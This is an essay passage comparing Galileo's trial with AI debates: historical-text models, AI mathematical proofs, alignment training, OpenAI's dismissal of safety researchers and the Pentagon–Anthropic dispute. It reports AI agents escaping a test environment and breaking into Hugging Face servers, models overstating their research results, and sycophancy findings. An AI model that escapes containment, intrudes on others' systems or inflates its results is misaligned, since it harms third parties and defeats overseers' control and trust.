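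Felin and Holweg argue that people can do better because they can believe something before the evidence supports it and then look for new evidence. Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The Wright brothers worked out that they had to solve three problems (lift, propulsion and steering), so they knew what experiments to run. Felin and Holweg write that "no rational Bayesian", meaning nobody who fitted their beliefs to the evidence, should have believed in powered flight at the time.

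They exaggerate how weak the evidence for human flight was. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glider flights before his fatal crash in 1896. A long run of failures also shows that something is difficult, not impossible. They admit that they picked the example "opportunistically", since many beliefs that defy the evidence really are delusions. But they are right that somebody usually has to take an unlikely idea seriously before anyone will test it.

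Christopher Graney responded on the Vatican Observatory website. The word "delusional" reminded him of the theologians of 1616, who had called the Copernican doctrine "foolish and absurd in philosophy". He agreed that human minds differ from computers, but ended by joking that the Inquisition put Galileo on trial because its AIs said it was the right thing to do. The joke raises a problem for Felin and Holweg, whether or not Graney meant it to. Eleven human theologians gave the verdict that Felin and Holweg expect from a machine, so that verdict can't show that machines lack an ability humans have.

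### What a good reader would have concluded

In 1633 nobody had detected stellar parallax, the Copernican system required enormous stars, and Tycho's system explained the phases of Venus with the Earth at rest. The Sun-centred universe of the time was also false in some respects. *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) points out that in Kepler's version the Sun was the centre of the whole universe and every star was far larger than the Sun.

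A reader is well calibrated if about 30% of the claims she considers 30% likely turn out to be true. Suppose such a reader in 1633 thought there was a 30% chance that the Earth moves. She would have sided against Galileo and been wrong, but she should expect to be wrong about three in every ten such claims. One mistake is almost no evidence of how well she, or an AI model, reasons.

Asking the model to choose between Ptolemy's system and Tycho's would be a better test. The phases of Venus had refuted Ptolemy's system, but most of the books still assumed it or something like it. A model that only repeated the majority view would prefer Ptolemy's system, while one that weighed the arguments would reject it and remain unsure whether the Earth moved.

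Another test would be to train a second model on the books of 1750 and see whether its answer changed. In the 1750s the Jesuit Pietro Lazzari advised the Church to drop its general ban on Copernican books. He wrote that excellent astronomers and physicists had rejected the Earth's motion when the idea was new, but that the evidence since Newton favoured it. A model whose answers depended on the evidence should give a different answer for the same reason.

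### Does a model count statements?

Felin and Holweg are right that a language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in its training texts, but each prediction depends on the words before it. A good model will predict something like "stands still" after "Ptolemy taught that the Earth" and "moves" after "Copernicus taught that the Earth". To do this, it has to learn both views and who held them. Its answer to a direct question can still depend on how common each view is in the training texts, but it can also depend on the wording of the question and any later training.

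A model can also predict text more accurately by learning a rule than by remembering examples. The best evidence comes from *Introducing talkie*, in which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained on English texts from before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991, and asked it to write new ones. One program encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

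The model talkie had only limited success at writing Python. Its correct programs were all single lines or slight changes to the examples, even with up to 100 attempts at each problem, and models trained on the web did far better. But its books contained no Python, so it had to do more than repeat the most common statement in them.

In early 2024, Felin and Holweg allowed that future systems might reason as people do. As a fair test, they pointed to a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. On a later, harder version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, the company's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

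### A network that found Sun-centred angles

Iten, Metger and colleagues came closer to repeating Copernicus's work in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018). They gave a small neural network, SciNet, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth. The network had to compress these into two numbers and use them to predict where the Sun and Mars would appear in later weeks. It could change each number from one week to the next only by adding a fixed amount. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations, enough to cover Copernicus's lifetime.

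Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts east against the stars but sometimes turns back for several weeks, so no fixed weekly step can describe its path. Seen from the Sun, the Earth moves forward about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. SciNet was trained only on angles seen from the Earth, but its two numbers after training were combinations of the two planets' angles as seen from the Sun. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) later repeated the result with the same set-up.

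Iten and colleagues made the problem much easier by simulating perfectly circular orbits and requiring the two numbers to change in the simplest possible way. Copernicus had to decide for himself that this kind of simplicity was worth pursuing.

SciNet's result also doesn't show that the Earth moves. The direction from the Sun to the Earth is always opposite to the direction from the Earth to the Sun, so the first angle describes Tycho's Sun circling a motionless Earth just as well as it describes Copernicus's Earth circling the Sun. The second angle describes Mars circling the Sun, which it does in both systems. SciNet found a simple description that Copernicus and Tycho shared, so this description could not have settled their disagreement.

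Other models have learned about orbits without finding the law behind them. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many imaginary planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. This supports Felin and Holweg's view that learning patterns in data is not the same as understanding what causes them.

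### Models with an old library

Asking a current chatbot to pretend that it is 1633 would not settle the question. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that such instructions do not reliably remove what a model has learned about later events. Researchers have therefore begun to train new models only on old texts.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on texts from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory and relativity. He gave it descriptions of puzzling experimental results, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of 1905. But Hla reports that the model mostly failed, imitating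 the language of old physics books without working out how the results were related.

The failure is weak evidence about AI in general because the model was so weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) compared several historical models on multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters (billions) | Correct answers |
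|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 2025 | 4 | 51.6% |

Some of the questions may have relied on knowledge or wording from after 1900. Even so, a student who did no better than chance on this test would be unlikely to discover relativity.

Successes would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into the training texts. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and old books may have modern introductions. Talkie's texts should end in 1930, but the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If it proposed a discovery from the 1930s, its training texts might have already described that discovery.

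Luo and colleagues took more precautions with their own model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from its 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. They taught it to answer questions using replies made almost entirely of words from the old passages. To check whether later text had leaked in, they measured how well the model predicted text about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It did worse on events after 1913, as expected, while the accuracy of a modern model's predictions changed little over time.

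A model trained only on text from before 1633 would be harder to build than TypewriterLM. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century, and far less survives from before 1633. Much of the scholarly writing from that earlier period is in Latin.

### Hassabis's test and Einstein's jump

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

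This test is fairer than Felin and Holweg's because a clever reader in 1911 had relevant evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. But by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the AI would start with some of his most original ideas.

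*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions in general relativity but could not have invented them. Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a rule that would explain something puzzling. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and could not deduce its starting assumptions because deduction needs assumptions to start from. He thinks AI would need a realistic internal model of the physical world before it could invent such assumptions.

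Zahavy's argument fits the results from Machina Mirabilis, but it does not show that language models can never make such a jump. Einstein had read widely in physics and philosophy, and nobody knows exactly how he combined them.

An AI might also pass Hassabis's test and still find no new theory of physics today. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that, in that case, the remaining theories may be too complex, or too hard to test by experiment, for people or machines to find.

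### Original work in 2026

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives Felin and Holweg's pessimism a mathematical form. It counts a statement as a discovery if it is true and absent from the training data. If, given those data, no unseen statement has more than a 1 in 1,100 chance of being true, then on average at most 1 in 1,100 of the model's guesses among unseen statements will be right. This holds however the model divides its guesses, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The paper puts the maximum success rate at roughly e⁻ᵐ, where *m* measures how rare true statements are and is about 7 in this example.

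But a low success rate matters much less if someone can easily check the guesses. If each guess has a 1 in 1,100 chance of being right, 5,000 independent guesses have about a 99% chance of producing at least one discovery. The limit also assumes that the data never make an unseen truth likely. That seems wrong for arithmetic, where someone who has learned the rules can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

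AI has made its clearest discoveries in mathematics, where a proof is unusually easy to check. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had based many other results. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The usual methods for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero take a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the list's length, and researchers assumed that nobody could get the exponent below 2. The new method gets it down to 1.9992. The other assumption concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

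The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. But the model had learned from a literature that treated both assumptions as probably true, and it found a proof that they were false. Felin and Holweg's hypothetical model, trained on the books of 1633, was supposed to be unable to contradict them in this way.

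Zahavy could classify this as deduction, which he already expected AI to do well. An earlier case is harder to classify. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, but added that it still combined ideas already in the literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's.

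AI has done worse at inventing methods that it must test by experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. These models could experiment, which Felin and Holweg had said models cannot do, but they did not use their experiments well.

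### Does alignment training enforce orthodoxy?

Felin and Holweg's argument is about what a model learns from its training texts. Some critics make the stronger claim that AI companies then train their models to defend orthodoxy as the medieval Church did. Rogers's self-published essay *The Digital Cathedral* (2026) sets out this claim in full.

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Rogers argues that such training teaches models to treat agreement with approved sources as truth and disagreement as error. He compares the accepted textbooks to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* and the model's filter to the Church's Index of banned books. He thinks AI is more dangerous than the Church was, because it answers everyone instantly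 and learns from its own output. A revolution in physics might then fail because nobody would hear of it.

Rogers's history is badly wrong. He writes that the Church enforced the astronomy of Aristotle and Ptolemy for over 1,400 years, roughly the time between Ptolemy and Copernicus. For most of that period, scholars in western Europe did not have the main works of either man in Latin. The Paris arts faculty did not require Aristotle's books on nature until 1255. Buridan and Oresme later discussed a turning Earth openly, and Rome first banned books that taught it in 1616. Astronomy also advanced elsewhere. In fourteenth-century Damascus, Ibn al-Shatir replaced Ptolemy's model of the Moon with a better one. Rogers lists books by Edward Grant and David Lindberg among his references, but their work contradicts his account.

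He is also wrong that AI cannot judge whether mathematics is consistent, as the October proof shows. But alignment training does seem to make models less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found that training a model on human preferences made its answers less varied than training it to imitate good examples did. A model's answers could become less varied without becoming more orthodox.

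The same training can even push a model away from orthodoxy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often change their answers to match the user's beliefs, partly because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. A chatbot may therefore be too encouraging to someone with a mistaken theory of physics. Rogers gives no example of an AI rejecting a theory that later proved right.

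Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined about 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but as a group covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Most of the AI they used was older machine learning, so alignment training can't be the main cause. More likely, AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

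Qadri and colleagues argue more carefully about consensus by comparing language models with encyclopedias. An encyclopedia article has a named author whom readers can challenge. A language model blends many sources into one confident answer, and readers cannot see which views were common or rare in its training texts. This can hide disagreement without the deliberate effort that censorship required, though Qadri and colleagues did not measure how often it happens. Users can ask for opposing views, and developers can train models to offer them, so the problem is easier to address than a ban on books was.

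Rogers proposes that models should judge a theory by whether it is logically consistent and agrees with observations, rather than by whether it matches the textbooks. This is sensible advice, but it would not have settled the dispute in 1633, because the systems of Copernicus and Tycho could both pass that test. An AI that followed it would have had to answer that both were still possible. The Inquisition punished Galileo partly for treating the Earth's motion as probable, so it could have objected even to that answer.

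### AI and the Galileo myth

In 2024 Graney asked Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used AI to write its answers, what the Church's problem with Galileo had been. Part of the answer came from something he had helped write. But the answer also included the false claim that the Church had said Galileo "could not be a devoted Catholic and a scientist at the same time". Jesuit astronomers such as Christoph Scheiner were both. Graney writes on the Vatican Observatory website that he followed Bing's footnote to a project he would have graded a B, which pupils at Roedean School in England had made in 1999.

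Graney suspects that Bing was reflecting a widespread belief that nobody can be both religious and a scientist. That would fit Felin and Holweg's account, in which a model repeats whatever people write most often. But Bing took the sentence almost word for word from one obscure page, so the immediate fault was its choice of source. Graney could discover this in a few clicks because Bing linked to the page. If a model had produced the same sentence from its training alone, he would have had no link to follow.

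## Who, if anyone, holds the Church's position in disputes over AI?

Nobody in the disputes over AI holds the position the Church held in 1633, although people have assigned it to AI companies, governments and the Vatican. But some of the Church's methods have close counterparts today, mostly in how governments treat AI companies and how those companies treat their staff.

### A part for every opponent

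LeCun casts the companies that worry most about safety as the Church. At VivaTech he said the idea that only a few people are capable of controlling AI showed a "superiority complex". French Tech Journal takes the comparison further than he did, describing a "safety priesthood" and saying LeCun attacked the industry's beliefs "one heresy at a time". But he was also responding to the government order against Anthropic, and on his account the Church was both the company and the officials who had just shut down its models.

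Rogers assigns the Church's position to developers who train models to agree with textbooks, and Orban assigns it to Pope Leo. Paolo Benanti, a moral philosopher who advises the Vatican on AI, faced a similar charge when he argued that AI must never become humanity's master. One reader commented that his verdict on machines "already condemns them to eternal slavery" before anyone has investigated what they are. Another reader made a better objection, which accuses him of nothing and doesn't depend on a comparison with Galileo. Even if humans have souls and machines don't, this reader argued, nobody knows what souls do, so we can't infer from their absence what machines will never be able to do.

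Most of these comparisons work equally well with the roles reversed. LeCun casts Anthropic as the censor, but the Pentagon punished the company after it refused to drop its conditions. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been working towards limits on AI systems that people cannot monitor. Someone who shares LeCun's views could call them would-be censors, while someone else could call them dissidents because they lost their jobs.

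Speakers can swap the parts so easily because the popular story makes the Church powerful, sure of itself, unwilling to look at evidence, and wrong. An opponent with any one of these traits can be cast as the Church. But in Italy the damage depended on the power to enforce a ban, and the same person can hold such power over some people and be subject to it himself. Buridan worked under an oath that limited what he could conclude, and as rector he signed a statute limiting other masters. Comparing the methods is more useful than comparing the characters.

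### Six methods of control

| Method | The Church's form | Closest form in AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A bishop's delegate and an inquisitor approved each book | A government licence to supply a model | Examiners can test what a model does |
| Lists of forbidden content | Tempier's articles, the Index | Requests that a company trains its model to refuse | Each list covers one company's products |
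| Oaths | Arts masters swore to decide for the faith | Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements | The agreements govern what people say, not what they conclude |
| Patronage | The Medici and Urban VIII | Employers and government contracts | People can more easily find another patron |
| Secret proceedings | Galileo had to guess the charge | Internal company investigations | The accused can publish their side |
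| Limits on who may speak | Arts masters kept out of pure theology | Rules on talking to outside evaluators | The rules cover one company's information, not a whole subject |

Much of what people call approval before release is voluntary. In a 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it let independent experts test its models before release and whether it would give government agencies its next model to test. OpenAI could refuse, whereas a bishop's examiner could stop a book from being printed. The order of June 2026 was much closer to the old licensing. So was a request that October, when twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

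The Church could use the Index to ban a book on plants because its author was a Lutheran. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is a poor match for this, because the developers object to the content itself. The June order is a better match, because it cut off foreigners regardless of what they wanted to use the model for.

The nearest thing to Buridan's oath is an agreement never to criticise an employer. Former OpenAI staff wrote in 2024 that the company had demanded this when they resigned, and that they stood to lose millions of dollars in vested equity if they refused. That June, current and former employees of leading AI companies called for a right to warn the public, in a letter that VentureBeat reprinted. Such an agreement goes beyond secrecy because it forbids opinions as well as information. But a person who signs it can still privately conclude that the company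 is reckless, whereas Buridan had sworn to reach a particular conclusion.

Patronage has changed less than the other methods. LeCun recalls that he and Meta's technology chief argued for weeks that the company should publish its Llama 2 model before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Meta has since become more secretive, and LeCun left partly because of talk of restricting research publications. He then started his own company. Galileo had no such option after 1633, because the Inquisition had forbidden publication of anything he wrote, and no Catholic patron could lift the ban.

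Companies also influence who speaks about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over decisions about what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. His complaint resembles those of arts masters whom the theologians kept from discussing theology, except that Kokotajlo could speak freely once he left.

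### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By 1 October, three OpenAI employees had lost their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and he and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Jasmine Wang had been a programme manager on the safety team.

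OpenAI first accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information and "breaking the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear policy violations, but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

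The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about a new model to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and the researchers add in the letter that OpenAI was still working out its policies for an unprecedented investigation.

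Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

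More of the company's case came out later that month. Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had some reason to be nervous, since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

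The public evidence does not show who is right. People use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and out of ordinary caution. Balesni did share some materials, so part of the disagreement may be over what counted as sensitive and who could approve sharing it. Galileo's case involved a similar disagreement about a rule, since Bellarmine's certificate described a narrower prohibition than the Inquisition's record did.

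The two cases otherwise differ greatly. OpenAI did not ask the researchers to renounce an opinion, and their letter quotes a senior colleague who agreed with them on the need to monitor AI. They lost their jobs but remained free, and a week after the news broke they published a defence that anyone could read. The House Democrats then asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

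The researchers could be right to fear that their colleagues will now keep quiet, even if the dismissals were justified. Everybody at OpenAI knows who was dismissed, but hardly anybody knows what the company thinks they did, so staff can't be sure of avoiding the same offence. In 1277, by contrast, Tempier listed the errors without naming any of the scholars.

OpenAI's earlier firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner came closer to an inquiry into belief. Zvi Mowshowitz retells Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* (2024). Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about weak security, and he said the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty before firing him. If his account is accurate, his opinions were part of the investigation, as Galileo's were in June 1633.

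### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

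Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts ruled differently. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

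The rulings concern different laws, so both can be right. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed with the second and was considering further review. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, calls that ruling troubling because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

Either party could be cast as the Church. Anthropic's supporters see a government that punished a company for its stated opinions. The Pentagon sees a private company that was trying to decide which lawful acts an elected government could carry out, and that could enforce its decision by changing the model. The first comparison is stronger because it requires a penalty for speech, and the California court found one. Anthropic could refuse to sell on other terms, but it could not punish the Pentagon for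 disagreeing.

The closest historical parallel to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is patronage. Urban VIII favoured Galileo, then felt deceived by him and turned on him. A buyer that stops trusting a supplier may likewise stop buying. The Pentagon went further by restricting its contractors' use of Claude, much as Tempier threatened those who listened to a forbidden teaching as well as those who taught it. But contractors can still use Claude in their other work. Anthropic could also challenge the government before independent judges, whereas Galileo's judges answered to Urban, who was directing the case.

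### Truth, competition and the courts

The Church claimed authority over what was true and punished people for their beliefs. It made Galileo kneel and renounce an opinion. Nothing in the disputes at OpenAI or the Pentagon is comparable. AI companies mostly restrict access to their models and secrets, and a customer who can't use one company's model can still believe what he likes and try a competitor's. Researchers also move between companies, like Korbak, who worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI.

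A government resembles the Church more than a company does, because it can compel everyone in its territory. But courts can overrule the American government, as one did in August, and voters can replace it.

These protections have limits. Competition doesn't help customers or staff if every company adopts the same restriction, and a model may be outdated before a court decides a case about it. The OpenAI researchers wanted companies to agree on common limits for systems that people cannot monitor. Such an agreement could be a sensible precaution or a way to shut out rivals, depending on how dangerous those systems are, and we can't learn that from the history of the Church.

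### Can enforcing one falsehood drive out honest people?

In *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that an authority can damage science without being hostile to it. He accepts for the sake of argument that the Church never burned anyone merely for studying nature. Servetus died for his views on the Trinity, and Bruno for other heresies. But Alexander thinks the same curiosity drove their science and their heresy, and that people who question accepted astronomy will also question the Bible.

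Alexander asks the reader to imagine a government that insists thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on the claim, but officials can't admit it is false. People who believe the government loves truth assume it would welcome a correction. Alexander compares them to Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who wrote to Stalin's government to explain how it could run the economy better, and was lucky to survive.

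In the parable, the most observant and honest people speak up first, and the government gets rid of them. Good teachers go next, because their students keep noticing the problem. Careerists who will vouch for the official view take the empty posts. The error also spreads to physicists, who must calculate the speed of light one way in thunderstorms and another everywhere else. Alexander concludes that the Church "accidentally created a honeytrap that attracted and destroyed scientifically curious people".

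Another Soviet mathematician, Andrey Kolmogorov, avoided the trap. He said whatever the state wanted about politics, pursued the truth in mathematics and used his position to protect others. Alexander thinks this works only for people who can see where the danger is, so he wants them to warn the rest through a "whisper network".

Alexander says he is not a historian, and his medieval evidence is thin. Only two of his five main examples lived in the Middle Ages, and the records about one of them, Roger Bacon, are unclear. The other, the physician Pietro d'Abano, seems to have written books of magic, so if his curiosity led to his persecution, it was for a mistaken belief. To show that curiosity led to persecution, Alexander would also have to count the curious people the Church left alone.

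Buridan and Oresme both prospered in fourteenth-century Paris, although they had argued at length for ideas that contradicted Aristotle and were hard to reconcile with the Bible. Their university's rules were public, unlike those in the parable. Buridan could tell his students that he was deciding a question in favor of the faith because he had sworn to, while nobody in the parable can say something similar.

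Honest inquiry also did not reliably lead to forbidden conclusions, since people in Paris could not observe whether the world had a beginning as they could observe a storm. One of Alexander's readers made a similar objection and added that medieval theology, unlike the claim about thunder, was useful to the society that enforced it.

One pair of Paris scholars does fit the argument. The theologians condemned Jean de Mirecourt but not Buridan, who was more tactful and whose philosophy Moody thinks was very similar. Buridan's position resembles Kolmogorov's, and he had also signed a statute against other masters, which matches the "complicity" in Alexander's title.

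Italy under the Roman Inquisition fits better. After 1616 the Church enforced the claim that the Earth stands still, which astronomers could test, and the evidence against it kept growing. Blasutto and de la Croix found that the Italian scholars on the early Index were unusually prolific. Alexander would expect this, though prolific authors also have more chances to offend. But even in Italy, a careful astronomer like Cassini could confirm part of Kepler's work inside a church.

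A company that only asks its staff to keep secrets is not enforcing a falsehood. Alexander's full argument would apply if employees had to vouch for something they doubted, such as the safety of a new model. His point about unspoken rules applies more widely. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect honest employees better than a whisper network, which Alexander expected the authorities to target. They would also help the company, because an investigator who finds disappearing messages can't tell whether they hid a leak or a sincere worry.
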